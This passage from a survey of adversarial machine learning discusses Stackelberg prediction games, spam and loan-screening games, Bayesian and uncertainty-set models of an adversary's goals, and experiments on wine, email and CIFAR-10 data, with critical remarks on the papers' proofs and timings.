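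The learner must choose $w$ to minimise $\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2$. Since $w$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of $p_i$, the problem is not convex, and a method that only moves downhill can end in a local minimum. But four papers describe ways to find the global minimum.

### Four routes to the global optimum

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding took the first step in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, describe the method and improve on it. Write $X$ for the matrix of original data, $y$ and $z$ for the lists of true values and targets, and $\alpha=\lVert w\rVert^2/\gamma$. The learner's total squared error is then

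$$\frac{\lVert\alpha z+Xw-(1+\alpha)y\rVert^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}.$$

Bishop and colleagues guess a value $q$ for the smallest possible error, subtract $q$ times the denominator from the numerator, and minimize the result over $w$. The guess was too high if the minimum is negative, because some $w$ then achieves an error below $q$, and too low if the minimum is positive. Each test halves the range that can contain the true value.

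The test is itself a non-convex problem, but it involves only quadratic expressions and one quadratic constraint. The S-lemma converts such a problem exactly into a semidefinite program, which is a convex problem where a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the search required solving about 30 of these programs. With $d$ features, each step in solving one takes a number of operations proportional to $d^3$.

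In 2021, Wang and colleagues removed the search. They ask directly for the largest $\mu$ such that no $w$ has an error below $\mu$. By the S-lemma, this is the problem

$$\max_{\mu,\lambda}\ \mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\alpha z+Xw-(1+\alpha)y\rVert^2-\mu(1+\alpha)^2+\lambda\Big(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma}-\alpha\Big)\ge0\ \text{ for all } w,\alpha.$$

This is a single semidefinite program with two unknown numbers. Rotating the coordinates leaves the matrix in the constraint with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and in the last row and column. The constraint then splits into one small condition for each coordinate, which turns the problem into a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that is much faster to solve. The slowest step is now the rotation, which requires all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with $d+1$ rows.

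Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss via Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, avoid the rotation by changing variables:

$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad\tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

A short calculation shows that $\lVert\tilde w\rVert^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$, so every $w$ corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. The manipulated predictions, which were fractions in $w$, become linear:

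$$p=\frac{1+\tilde\alpha}{2}\,z+\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}\,X\tilde w.$$

The learner now has an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere. In the wine example, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tilde\alpha=-\tfrac13$. The target then contributes 2.67 and the data 3.33, which again add up to 6. Only the point $\tilde\alpha=1$, which represents infinitely large weights where every supplier gets exactly the prediction it wants, has no matching $w$.

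A sphere is not a convex set, but this problem has an exact test for a global minimum. Write the squared error as $r^THr+2g^Tr$ plus a constant, where $r$ combines $\tilde w$ and $\tilde\alpha$. A point $r$ on the sphere is a global minimum exactly when some number $\lambda$ satisfies

$$(H+\lambda I)\,r=-g\quad\text{and}\quad H+\lambda I\ \text{has no negative eigenvalues}.$$

Wang and colleagues find such a point with a Krylov method, which builds the solution from the vectors $g$, $Hg$, $H^2g$ and so on. The method only multiplies the data by vectors, so it can skip zeros in the data. The number of operations needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the smallest error grows roughly like $N/\sqrt\epsilon$, where $N$ is the number of non-zero entries in $X$.

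The fourth method, from *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, keeps two copies of $r$, one that minimises the squared error and one that stays on the sphere. Each round updates the first copy by solving a linear system, rescales the second to length 1, and adds the remaining difference to a running correction that pulls the copies together. The matrix in the linear system never changes, so a computer can do most of the computation on it once, before the first round.

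The papers all contain timings for 1,000 samples with 2,000 features, few or none of them zero, and $\gamma=0.01$:

| Method | Main work | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection (2020) | about 30 semidefinite programs | 7,496 |
| Single program (2021) | one semidefinite program | 178 |
| Cone program (2021) | one set of eigenvectors, one small program | 0.78 |
| Krylov method on the sphere (2022) | products of data and vectors | 0.06 |
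| Two-copy method on the sphere (2026) | one matrix factorisation or inverse, then cheap rounds | 0.12 to 0.25 |

The first three times come from the 2021 paper, which also contains the timing for the 2020 method. Its headline claim that the cone program is over 20,000 times faster than bisection excludes the time for computing the eigenvectors. The table includes that time, which reduces the factor to about 9,700. When Wang and colleagues timed the whole cone procedure again in 2022, it took 2.4 seconds.

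The 2026 times come from a different computer, on which the Krylov method took 0.12 seconds. The two-copy method does best on very sparse data. With 15,000 samples, 30,000 features and one entry in 10,000 non-zero, it took 0.68 seconds, compared with 1.35 for the Krylov method and 342 for the cone program. But in 2022, on a problem of the same size and sparsity, the Krylov method took only 0.037 seconds and the cone program took 991. A newer computer that makes the cone program three times faster should not make the Krylov method 36 times slower, so the 2026 comparison may reflect how the Krylov method was set up.

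The proof of global optimality in the 2026 paper also has a gap. It shows that the two copies approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, then assumes that every such point is a global minimum, which is false on a sphere. For example, finding the point on a sphere nearest to an outside location is a least-squares problem of this kind, but the farthest point also satisfies the first-order conditions. The proof omits the condition on the eigenvalues of $H+\lambda I$, which a user could check after each run. In the experiments, the errors still matched those of the cone program to within 0.01%.

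In the 2021 tests on data about 1,599 red wines, the three methods that find the global optimum had lower average errors than ridge regression, which ignores manipulation, and than a local solver for the 2011 model. But the wine producers were hypothetical. Wang and colleagues gave every wine a target of at least 6 in one test and at least 8 in another, and the learner knew all the targets, so the result supports the algorithms more than it supports the model of how producers behave.

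### Several best replies and limited changes

All these methods depend on a generator with a single, easily computed reply. In their 2024 paper, Benfield and colleagues drop both the feature mapping and the quadratic transformation cost that guarantee such a reply. Their adversary controls how often each word appears in new messages instead of editing existing ones. For each message, a word appears if a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each word, exceeds a threshold that the adversary sets. A steep, smooth curve replaces the sudden jump at the threshold so that the model is differentiable. The adversary also controls the curve's steepness.

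Benfield and colleagues use a case with one message to prove that this adversary can have several best replies. Reversing the sign of the steepness and reflecting the threshold about the random number produces the same message. This tie does not affect the learner's loss, because the messages are identical. Ties can affect it when one setting governs many messages, since two settings may give the adversary the same overall payoff but the learner different losses.

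An adversary with no transformation cost may also write nonsense. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, give the example of an email that asks people to click a link to recover a compromised account. They convert emails to vectors with the language model BERT and compare a rewrite with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A rewrite that kept the meaning had a similarity of 0.992 and a loss of 0.869 for the spammer, while a string of random letters had a similarity of 0.735 and a loss of 0.443. Without a restriction on rewrites, the model's spammer would send the random letters, even though they would not persuade anyone to click the link.

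Their remedy is a hard limit that lets the spammer choose only vectors whose similarity to the original is at least $\delta$, for example 0.9. The 2011 theorem doesn't apply under this limit, because the set of allowed vectors need not be convex.

The limit on cosine similarity doesn't restrict the vector's length. If some allowed direction gives a negative score, the spammer can lower the score indefinitely by making the vector longer, and if every allowed direction gives a positive score, the spammer can keep lowering it by shrinking the vector towards zero. Except in borderline cases, the problem as stated therefore has no best reply. Limiting length as well as direction would fix this. Each message's best replies would then all have the same score and cause the learner the same loss, so pessimistic and optimistic leaders would choose the same filter.

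Benfield and colleagues solve both models by searching for stationary points, where the first-order conditions hold. They acknowledge that an algorithm is unlikely to do better on non-convex problems. The result depends on where the search starts, and they needed many attempts to get a good classifier from the 2024 model.

In the 2025 tests, the models were trained on the 2,000 oldest items in each of two collections, one of emails and one of genuine and fake phone reviews, and tested on later years. Both models beat ordinary logistic regression in every year, but this comparison uses the best of many settings for each test year, which nobody could have chosen in advance. The trials with 100 random starting points are more informative. In those, the restricted model's results varied much less than the unrestricted model's, and the loosest limit, $\delta=0.9$, had the lowest median performance.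 This is some evidence that giving the adversary too much freedom makes the learner prepare for messages that nobody sends.

### Strategic classification

The same order of play appears in research on loans, admissions and hiring, where the data generators are applicants. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, 2016) gave this line of work its name. An institution publishes a decision rule, and applicants who want a favourable decision may change their features at a cost. The institution wants its decisions to match what the applicants were like before the changes.

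This model's payoffs are not zero-sum, although Benfield and colleagues list it among the zero-sum games in their 2024 paper. Only applicants who would fail to repay are the lender's opponents, just as only spammers are the email provider's opponents.

The main difference from the smooth spam game is that the applicant's reward is all or nothing. Applicants who already qualify under the rule change nothing, and others move just far enough to pass or don't move at all. Suppose a lender sees one number for each applicant, applicants above 5 will repay, and raising the number by one unit costs an applicant 1. If a loan is worth 2 to every applicant, a published threshold of 5 lets in everyone above 3. A lender who anticipates this sets the threshold at 7, which only applicants above 5 find worth reaching.

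The lender's decisions are then all correct, but creditworthy applicants between 5 and 7 have to spend up to 2 units to prove that they are creditworthy. The lender's cost function doesn't include that expense, so committing first gives the lender no reason to reduce it.

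## The case for planning around uncertain goals

The lender who raised the threshold from 5 to 7 had to know that a loan was worth exactly 2 to every applicant. If it is worth only 1, creditworthy applicants between 5 and 6 won't try to reach the threshold, and the lender loses their business. If it is worth 3, everyone above 4 gets a loan, including some who will default. Both the advantage of committing first and a Nash equilibrium depend on such numbers.

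Learners seldom know the data generator's goals exactly. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, remark that an internet security provider can hardly know how much its attackers earn. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) adds that opponents in security, law enforcement and competitive business deliberately hide such information. A learner can plan for this uncertainty by giving each possible goal a probability, or by listing the goals it considers possible and preparing for the worst of them.

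### A rival in the wine trade

*Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) imagines two competing wine brands. One rates its wines with a linear model that uses 11 measurements per wine. The other knows that its own wines are worse, so it hacks the system and alters the measurements, aiming for a score of zero for every wine.

The example uses real data on 4,898 white wines with quality scores between 0 and 10. The company commits to its weights first and knows the rival's cost factor $c$, which here measures how much the rival cares about the scores compared with the effort of tampering. For each candidate set of weights, the program simulates 100 steps of the rival's optimisation, then works backwards through them to find how the tampering depends on the weights. The rival's action during training is about 36,000 numbers, 11 for each of 3,263 wines.

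When $c$ is close to zero, the rival does not change the data and the company's model matches ridge regression. As $c$ grows, the error of ridge regression on the tampered test wines rises, while the error of the committed model stays almost constant. These results assume that the company knows $c$. Naveiro and Ríos Insua leave games with unknown costs to future work.

### A prior over the generator's costs

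Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, had already studied a learner who doesn't know $c$ but has a prior probability distribution $q$ over the generator's possible cost factors. Both players have squared losses, as in the Stackelberg game with numerical predictions. The only difference in the generator's cost $\theta_{+1}(w,\dot D;c)$ is that $c_i$ multiplies its loss on item $i$, whereas in the Stackelberg game $\gamma$ multiplied the cost of moving the data.

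The generator knows its own $c$. Its strategy is therefore a function $\sigma$ that states what it would do for every $c$ it might have. At a Bayesian equilibrium, the learner minimises its average cost over the prior, and the generator's strategy is optimal for each $c$ separately:

$$w^*\in\arg\min_w\ \mathbb E_{c\sim q}\big[\theta_{-1}(w,\sigma^*(c))\big],\qquad \sigma^*(c)\in\arg\min_{\dot D}\ \theta_{+1}(w^*,\dot D;c)\ \text{ for every } c.$$

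If the prior puts all its weight on one value of $c$, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The generator's reply is the one from the Stackelberg game with squared losses, with $\gamma=1/c_i$. The prediction after the change is

$$p_i=\frac{w^Tx_i+c_i\lVert w\rVert^2z_i}{1+c_i\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a wine has an honest prediction of 6, the rival's target is 0 and $\lVert w\rVert^2=0.5$. The rival either doesn't care ($c=0$) or cares a lot ($c=4$), with equal probability. The prediction will then be 6 or 2, which averages 4. A learner that replaced the prior with its mean, $c=2$, would expect a prediction of 3. It would overestimate the average damage because each additional unit of $c$ moves the prediction less than the one before.

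That learner would also ignore the spread. The expected squared error equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction, which is 4 in this example. At the equilibrium, the learner takes the possible data as given, and these data differ across values of $c$ only along $w^*$. If the changed features are $x_i+t_iw^*$, with $t_i$ depending on the unknown $c$, the predictions of another model $w$ on that wine would have variance $\operatorname{Var}(t_i)\,(w^Tw^*)^2$. Uncertainty about the rival therefore acts as an additional penalty on large weights in the direction that the rival exploits.

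### Existence and uniqueness under a prior

Großhans and colleagues found conditions under which this game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium. Their theorem covers quadratic costs and assumes that the expected cost factors are finite. Guo and colleagues extended it to other smooth, convex costs, including the logistic loss.

With a continuous prior, the generator's strategy contains infinitely many unknowns, one changed dataset for each possible $c$. Guo and colleagues handle this by averaging the usual monotonicity condition over the prior. Write $u_c=(w,\sigma(c))$ for the actions when the cost factors are $c$, and $g_c$ for the players' gradients. The condition is

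$$\mathbb E_{c\sim q}\Big[\big(g_c(u_c)-g_c(u'_c)\big)^T(u_c-u'_c)\Big]>0$$

for any two different pairs of strategies. If the sets of strategies are also compact and convex, there is exactly one equilibrium.

Because of the averaging, uncertainty about the sender can remove extra equilibria. In the newsletter game with $\rho_{-1}=1$, there are three equilibria if the learner knows that the sender has $\rho_{+1}=0.2$. If the sender instead has $\rho_{+1}=0.2$ with probability 10% and $\rho_{+1}=4$ otherwise, only one equilibrium remains. This is because the averaged condition holds whenever $\rho_{-1}$ is at least the average of $1/\rho_{+1}$, which is 0.725 here. The learner no longer adapts enough to the style of the flexible sender, the one with $\rho_{+1}=0.2$, for that adaptation and the sender's style to reinforce each other.

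If the prior has only $K$ possible values, the problem becomes finite but large. With 500 emails, 50 features and ten values, the equilibrium consists of 250,050 numbers. Guo and colleagues propose an algorithm that draws one value per round from the prior and updates only the model and that value's dataset, so the work per round doesn't grow with $K$. Under a stronger version of the monotonicity condition, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

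### Regression experiments

For squared generator losses, Guo and colleagues suggest a simpler method. The learner inserts the formula for the generator's reply into its own cost, averages over the prior and minimises over $w$. The result is the best commitment for a learner who moves first, not a Bayesian equilibrium as they describe it.

The two answers differ even when $c$ is known. For a single data point with $x=1$, $y=1$, generator's target $z=0$ and $c=1$, and a learner whose cost is its squared error plus $w^2$, the Nash equilibrium has $w=0.489$ and a learner's cost of 0.605. If the learner instead minimises its cost while accounting for the generator's reply, it chooses $w=0.404$ and its cost is 0.589.

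Großhans and colleagues compared their Bayesian equilibrium experimentally with Nash, minimax and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues used a similar design for Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. In each of ten repetitions, they trained on 500 emails, tested on 500 others, and drew the adversary's cost factors 500 times from the prior. They varied the mean and spread of normal, gamma and lognormal priors.

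Their method had lower errors than the 2013 algorithm, a Nash strategy that used only the prior's mean, and ridge regression. The Nash strategy and ridge regression did fairly well when the prior's variance was small and badly when it was large. This fits the wine calculation, in which the prior's mean leaves out its spread.

The adversary's costs came from the same prior that the learner used, so the experiment measures the value of a correct prior and gives little evidence about a learner whose prior is badly wrong. The advantage over the 2013 algorithm is also hard to interpret, because the new method solves a leader's problem and uses a different optimiser. Some of the normal priors also produce odd opponents. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the cost factors are negative, and a generator with a negative factor benefits when the prediction misses the generator's own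 target.

### Doing without a shared prior

A Bayesian equilibrium still requires a lot of shared knowledge. When the players move simultaneously, the generator has to predict $w^*$, which depends on the learner's prior, so a spammer would have to know what the email provider believes about spammers.

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this as unrealistic in security as knowing the costs themselves. They recommend adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender forms its own beliefs about the attacker and doesn't assume that the attacker shares or knows them. If the attacker will see the defence, the defender proceeds as follows:

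1. Draw a utility function and a set of beliefs that the attacker might have.
2. Compute the attack that would be best for such an attacker against a given defence $d$.
3. Repeat many times, to estimate the probability $p(a\mid d)$ of each attack $a$.
4. Choose the defence with the highest expected utility, $\int\psi(a,d)\,p(a\mid d)\,da$, where $\psi(a,d)$ is the defender's expected utility when defence $d$ meets attack $a$.

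To apply this, the wine company would draw many values of $c$, compute the rival's tampering for each, and choose the weights with the lowest average cost. Guo and colleagues' simpler method uses the same calculation, and it makes more sense as adversarial risk analysis than as a simultaneous equilibrium.

The defender's problem is harder if the attacker can't see the defence. The defender then needs beliefs about what the attacker expects the defender to do, and these depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects. Rios Insua and colleagues continue this chain until the defender has no more information, and use a non-informative distribution at that level. The stopping point is a judgement call, and the resulting defence is generally not part of an equilibrium.

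Loiseau and Roussillon (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, apply the Bayesian game to classification. An attacker generates all the data of one class, and the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective. The defender may choose any classifier, not only a linear one.

All of these methods need probabilities, and a provider that has never identified a spammer has little basis for estimating them. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) also treats the distribution of the players' private characteristics as unknown.

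### Incentive uncertainty sets

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, ask the learner only which goals are possible. Their setting is image recognition. An opponent may add a small disturbance $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$ to an image $x$ with true label $y$. Its goal is a table of utilities $u(y,\hat y)$ between 0 and 1, which states what the opponent gains when the classifier $f$ gives the answer $\hat y$. The opponent chooses

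$$\delta_u=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more if a car mistakes "stop" for "yield" than if it mistakes "no left turn" for "right turn only". An online seller wants a product to look more expensive, not cheaper.

The incentive uncertainty set $U$ contains every utility table that the learner considers possible. Strategic training, as Ehrenberg and colleagues call it, minimises the error under the worst of them:

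$$\min_f\ \max_{u\in U}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(y,f(x+\delta_u))\big],$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. This carries the minimax guarantee over from changes in the data to goals: whichever goal in $U$ the opponent has, the error stays at or below the computed maximum.

If $U$ contains every possible table, it contains the one that assigns 1 to every error. An opponent with that table causes an error on every image where $\Delta$ permits one. No other goal can do more harm, so the problem becomes ordinary adversarial training. At the other extreme, the learner believes that nobody has anything to gain. $U$ then contains only a table of zeros, the opponent leaves the images alone, and the problem becomes ordinary training on unaltered data.

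All other sets lie in between, provided that the opponent gains nothing from a correct answer:

$$\min_f\mathbb E[\ell(y,f(x))]\ \le\ \min_f\max_{u\in U}\mathbb E[\ell(y,f(x+\delta_u))]\ \le\ \min_f\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(y,f(x+\delta))\Big].$$

To see why, fix a classifier and look at one image. If the classifier already gets it wrong, an opponent with $u(y,y)=0$ has no reason to correct the mistake. It may switch to a more profitable error or do nothing, but the answer stays wrong. So the opponent never lowers the error, which gives the inequality on the left. For the one on the right, any error that the opponent causes is also available to the full adversary. Both comparisons hold for every image, every goal in $U$ and every classifier, so they survive averaging, taking the maximum over $U$ and minimising over $f$. (The argument assumes that an indifferent opponent leaves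 the image alone. Otherwise it might correct a mistake by accident.)

The proviso excludes the cooperative users of Levanon and Rosenfeld, whose changes can push the error below that of ordinary training.

The inequalities compare three optimal errors, each against a different opponent. They do not show how a classifier performs against an opponent it wasn't trained for, so that has to be tested by experiment.

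### Opponents who want a particular mistake

Ehrenberg and colleagues did much of their testing on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They used ResNet18, a standard neural network. It classified 93.1% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 79.8% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 45.5% against a full adversary.

The same network did better against opponents with narrower goals. Its accuracy averaged 69.9% when the opponent wanted one particular wrong answer for each class, and 58.5% when the opponent would accept any of three. Accuracy also varied with the exact goal, from 59.8% to 77.3% against opponents with a single target. Opponents were easier to resist if they wanted an animal to pass for a vehicle than if they wanted a dog to pass for a cat.

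When the learner knew the opponent's single target for each class, strategic training was on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training. The advantage fell to about 3 points when the opponent would accept most wrong answers.

When training against a set of goals, the learner needs to compute at most nine attacks per image. There are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign one wrong target to each of the ten classes, but an attack on a picture of a dog depends only on the target for dogs, which must be one of the nine other classes.

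Some sets need only one. Suppose that $U$ contains all opponents who gain only from changing the broad category, from animal to vehicle or the reverse. The most dangerous member accepts every answer in the wrong category. If it can't reach any of them, neither can an opponent with a shorter list, so training against this one member covers the whole set. The same reasoning works for opponents who gain only from errors within the category. The resulting accuracies, in per cent, were:

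| Training | Unaltered images | Opponent wants an error within the category | Opponent wants a change of category | Opponent wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strategic, within category | 78.9 | 52.5 | – | 40.7 |
| Strategic, change of category | 85.1 | – | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

A learner that trains strategically, believing that the opponent wants to change the category, gains 6 points against that opponent and 5.3 points on unaltered images. If the opponent instead wants any error, the learner loses 12.1 points. A learner that is certain of an attack and thinks only these two opponents are possible should therefore prefer strategic training only if it puts the probability of the category-changing opponent above about two thirds. The chance that nobody attacks makes strategic training more attractive.

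Knowing that the opponent stays within the category brings a smaller gain, 2.9 points against that opponent, and accuracy on unaltered images is slightly lower than with adversarial training. A full adversary mostly causes errors within the category anyway, because a dog looks more like a cat than like a truck. The information therefore rules out few of the attacks that matter.

On German road signs, a ResNet18 trained against errors within a category of sign scored 61.7% against the full adversary, while the adversarially trained network scored 53.9%. With exact optimisation and unlimited data, adversarial training would score at least as high as the other method on this test. Both methods only approximate the problems they are meant to solve, so this guarantee needn't hold for trained networks.

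### Training for the wrong goal

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner picks a single goal and gets it wrong. To hedge against this error, the learner trains against the chosen goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and against a randomly drawn alternative with probability $\varepsilon$. In this test, the alternatives were the other opponents with one target per class.

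When the chosen goal was correct, hedging reduced the network's advantage over adversarial training but didn't remove it, even against the hardest opponent at $\varepsilon=0.8$. When the chosen goal was wrong, the researchers looked for the opponent in this class that did the most damage. More hedging helped, but even at $\varepsilon=1$ the network was less accurate than an adversarially trained one.

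A milder mistake did less harm. The learner trained against the easiest opponent, who mostly wanted changes of category, and then faced the worst of the other opponents who wanted such changes. Strategic training quickly caught up with adversarial training as $\varepsilon$ rose, and moved slightly ahead at about 0.7. So knowing the general kind of goal can be enough, if the learner allows for uncertainty about the details.

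This hedge is a simple prior over goals, and it gives up the guarantee that comes with the maximum over $U$. Suppose one classifier errs on 2% of images under a goal that has a 95% probability, and on 40% under a goal that has a 5% probability. Another errs on 5% under both. A learner with this prior would choose the first because its average error is lower, at 3.9%. A learner with both goals in $U$ would choose the second because its worst-case error is 5% rather than 40%. The prior makes better use of reliable probabilities, but the set is safer if the 5% probability was a guess.

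### When the learner doesn't know the original data

In all these models, the learner has the original training data and is unsure what the generator wants. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) reverses this. Both players' goals are common knowledge, but only the user knows the true dataset $D$. The learner starts with a prior over datasets, receives a possibly false report from the user, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses a model.

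The user faces no penalty for lying, and the learner can't check the report. In the other games, the transformation cost keeps the changed data close to the originals, but here a report is informative only if the user has a reason to make it so. At an equilibrium, the user sends the report that works best given how the learner interprets it, and the learner chooses the best model given what it can infer about $D$ from that report.

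The game always has a useless equilibrium, in which the user sends the same report whatever the data and the learner ignores it. Aryal and colleagues therefore ask whether it also has an influential equilibrium, in which different reports lead to different models.

Suppose the model is a single number. The best model for the true data is $w^*$, and the learner considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The learner wants to choose $w^*$, while the user wants $w^*+b$, with squared losses on both sides. The user can report "low" when $w^*$ is at most some threshold $t$ and "high" otherwise. A learner who believes the report chooses the middle of the interval, $t/2$ or $(1+t)/2$. For the report to be credible, a user with $w^*=t$ must be indifferent between the two models, so the preferred value has to lie halfway between them:

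$$t+b=\frac12\left(\frac t2+\frac{1+t}2\right),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t=\tfrac12-2b.$$

The threshold is positive only if the bias $b$ is less than $\tfrac14$. At $b=0.1$, the threshold is 0.3, and the learner chooses 0.15 or 0.65 depending on the report. If $b\ge\tfrac14$, the user prefers to say "high" whatever the data are, so the learner disregards the report and chooses 0.5.

When a model has several parameters, the players may disagree about some aspects of it and agree about others. In Aryal and colleagues' loan example, the learner's best model gives income and credit score a weight of ⅓ each, and the user would like 13/30 for each. They disagree about how generous the scores should be but agree on how much income should count relative to credit score. The user has no reason to lie about that comparison, so the learner can believe a report about it. Aryal and colleagues prove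 that if the learner's prior over the best parameters is spread equally in all directions around its mean, an influential equilibrium exists for a bias of any size.

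## How far the solutions differ when gains and losses are not mirror images

How much a learner loses by choosing the wrong solution concept depends on the game. A small invented game allows an exact comparison of the solutions, and experiments on real email give some idea of how much they differ in practice.

### A game of strictness and evasion

In the invented game, an email provider chooses how strict its filter is, a number $s$ between 0 and 1. A spammer chooses how much effort to put into evading it, a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Their costs are

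$$\theta_{-1}=a(1-s)+\tfrac12 s^2,\qquad \theta_{+1}=-a(1-s)+\tfrac12 a^2.$$

The amount of spam that gets through is $a(1-s)$, and the provider loses exactly what the spammer gains from it. Each of the other two terms affects only one player. A strict filter blocks legitimate mail, which adds $s^2/2$ to the provider's loss, and effort reduces the spammer's payoff by $a^2/2$.

A provider that ignores the spammer considers only the cost of strictness and chooses $s=0$. The spammer responds with full effort, and the provider's cost is 1.

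A minimax provider prepares for the most harmful effort, which is $a=1$ for every $s$ below 1. Its worst-case loss, $1-s+s^2/2$, is smallest at $s=1$. The spammer then has nothing to gain and gives up, but the provider still loses ½, all from blocking legitimate mail.

To find the Nash equilibrium, we set each player's derivative to zero, which gives $s=a$ for the provider and $a=1-s$ for the spammer. Both equations hold only at $s=a=\tfrac12$, where the provider's cost is $\tfrac14+\tfrac18=\tfrac38$.

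As the Stackelberg leader, the provider knows that the spammer will respond with $a=1-s$, so the provider's cost is $(1-s)^2+s^2/2$. The derivative, $-2(1-s)+s$, is zero at $s=\tfrac23$. The spammer's effort falls to $\tfrac13$ and the provider's cost to $\tfrac19+\tfrac29=\tfrac13$.

These costs assume that the spammer behaves as each solution expects, except for the provider that ignores it. The next table shows what each filter costs the provider against four kinds of spammer:

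| Filter | No effort ($a=0$) | Best response to the filter | Nash effort ($a=½$) | Full effort ($a=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the spammer, $s=0$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nash, $s=½$ | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Stackelberg, $s=⅔$ | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.389 | 0.556 |
| Minimax, $s=1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the four filters costs the least against the spammer it was built for. The minimax filter costs less than the Stackelberg filter only if the spammer's effort exceeds ⅚. Any effort above ⅔ against the Stackelberg filter costs the spammer more than the delivered spam is worth, so the minimax filter is the better choice only if the spammer is willing to lose money.

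### Zero-sum games in disguise

Suppose the provider still prepares for the worst, but assumes that the spammer dislikes effort. It then solves

$$\min_s\max_a\ \Big[a(1-s)+\tfrac12s^2-\tfrac12a^2\Big].$$

The inner maximum is at $a=1-s$, and its value is $\tfrac12(1-s)^2+\tfrac12s^2$. This is smallest at $s=\tfrac12$, which is the Nash filter. Much of the minimax solution's pessimism in this game thus comes from not penalizing effort.

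The match with the Nash filter is no accident. Suppose that the two players' costs always add up to one term that depends only on the model and another that depends only on the data:

$$\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D)+\theta_{+1}(w,\dot D)=f(w)+g(\dot D).$$

As with the private effort costs in the spam model, subtracting $g(\dot D)$ from the learner's cost and $f(w)$ from the generator's gives a zero-sum game with the same best responses. The two games are therefore strategically equivalent and have the same Nash equilibria. In the strictness game, where $f$ is $s^2/2$ and $g$ is $a^2/2$, the resulting zero-sum game is convex in $s$ and concave in $a$. It therefore has a saddle point, and its minimax filter is the Nash filter of the original game.

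Two players can both gain from the same change even if their game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. If both halve their equilibrium actions to ¼, the provider's cost falls from 0.375 to 0.219 and the spammer's from −0.125 to −0.156. This can't happen in a strictly competitive game, where any change that helps one player hurts the other. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, by Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, proves that every strictly competitive game is an affine transformation of a zero-sum game, where the transformation multiplies a player's payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant. The strictness game is not strictly competitive, although it has the same Nash equilibrium as a zero-sum game.

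The equivalence doesn't extend to a Stackelberg leader, which chooses $s=\tfrac12$ in the zero-sum version but $s=\tfrac23$ in the original game. In the original game, the leader gains nothing from the spammer's effort, so it has more reason to discourage that effort.

The two solutions can differ much more. Suppose that each unit of the spammer's effort also adds $k$ to the provider's loss, for processing extra messages. The Nash equilibrium stays at $s=a=\tfrac12$, since the provider can't change $ka$ while $a$ is fixed. If the provider moves first, its best strictness rises to $(2+k)/3$. With $k=1$, it chooses full strictness, the spammer makes no effort, and the provider's loss is ½, compared with ⅞ at the Nash equilibrium.

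The logistic losses in the spam game can't be separated in this way. If they could, changing the filter would change the sum of the losses by the same amount for every version of the data. Suppose a spam message has one feature, equal to 0 or 3, and the filter has one weight, equal to 0 or 1. The score is the feature times the weight. The two losses add up to 1.39 at a score of 0 and to 3.10 at a score of 3. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 therefore leaves the sum unchanged if the feature is 0 and increases it by 1.71 if the feature is 3.

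Penalizing the adversary for effort is not enough to make a minimax learner choose a Nash equilibrium filter. In the newsletter game, for example, a minimax learner picks $w=0$ and has a loss of 0.693 with or without the penalty, compared with 0.425 at the good Nash equilibria.

### Four collections of email

Brückner and Scheffer in 2011 and Brückner and colleagues in 2012 compared the different filters on the same four collections:

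| Collection | Messages | Period |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial email provider | 169,612 | 2007–2010 |
| Public mailing lists, plus spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | 1999–2006 |
| The researchers' own mail, including newsletters | 108,178 | 2005–2010 |
| TREC 2007, a public test collection | 75,496 | a few months of 2007 |

Between 65% and 77% of the messages in each collection are spam, according to Brückner's thesis.

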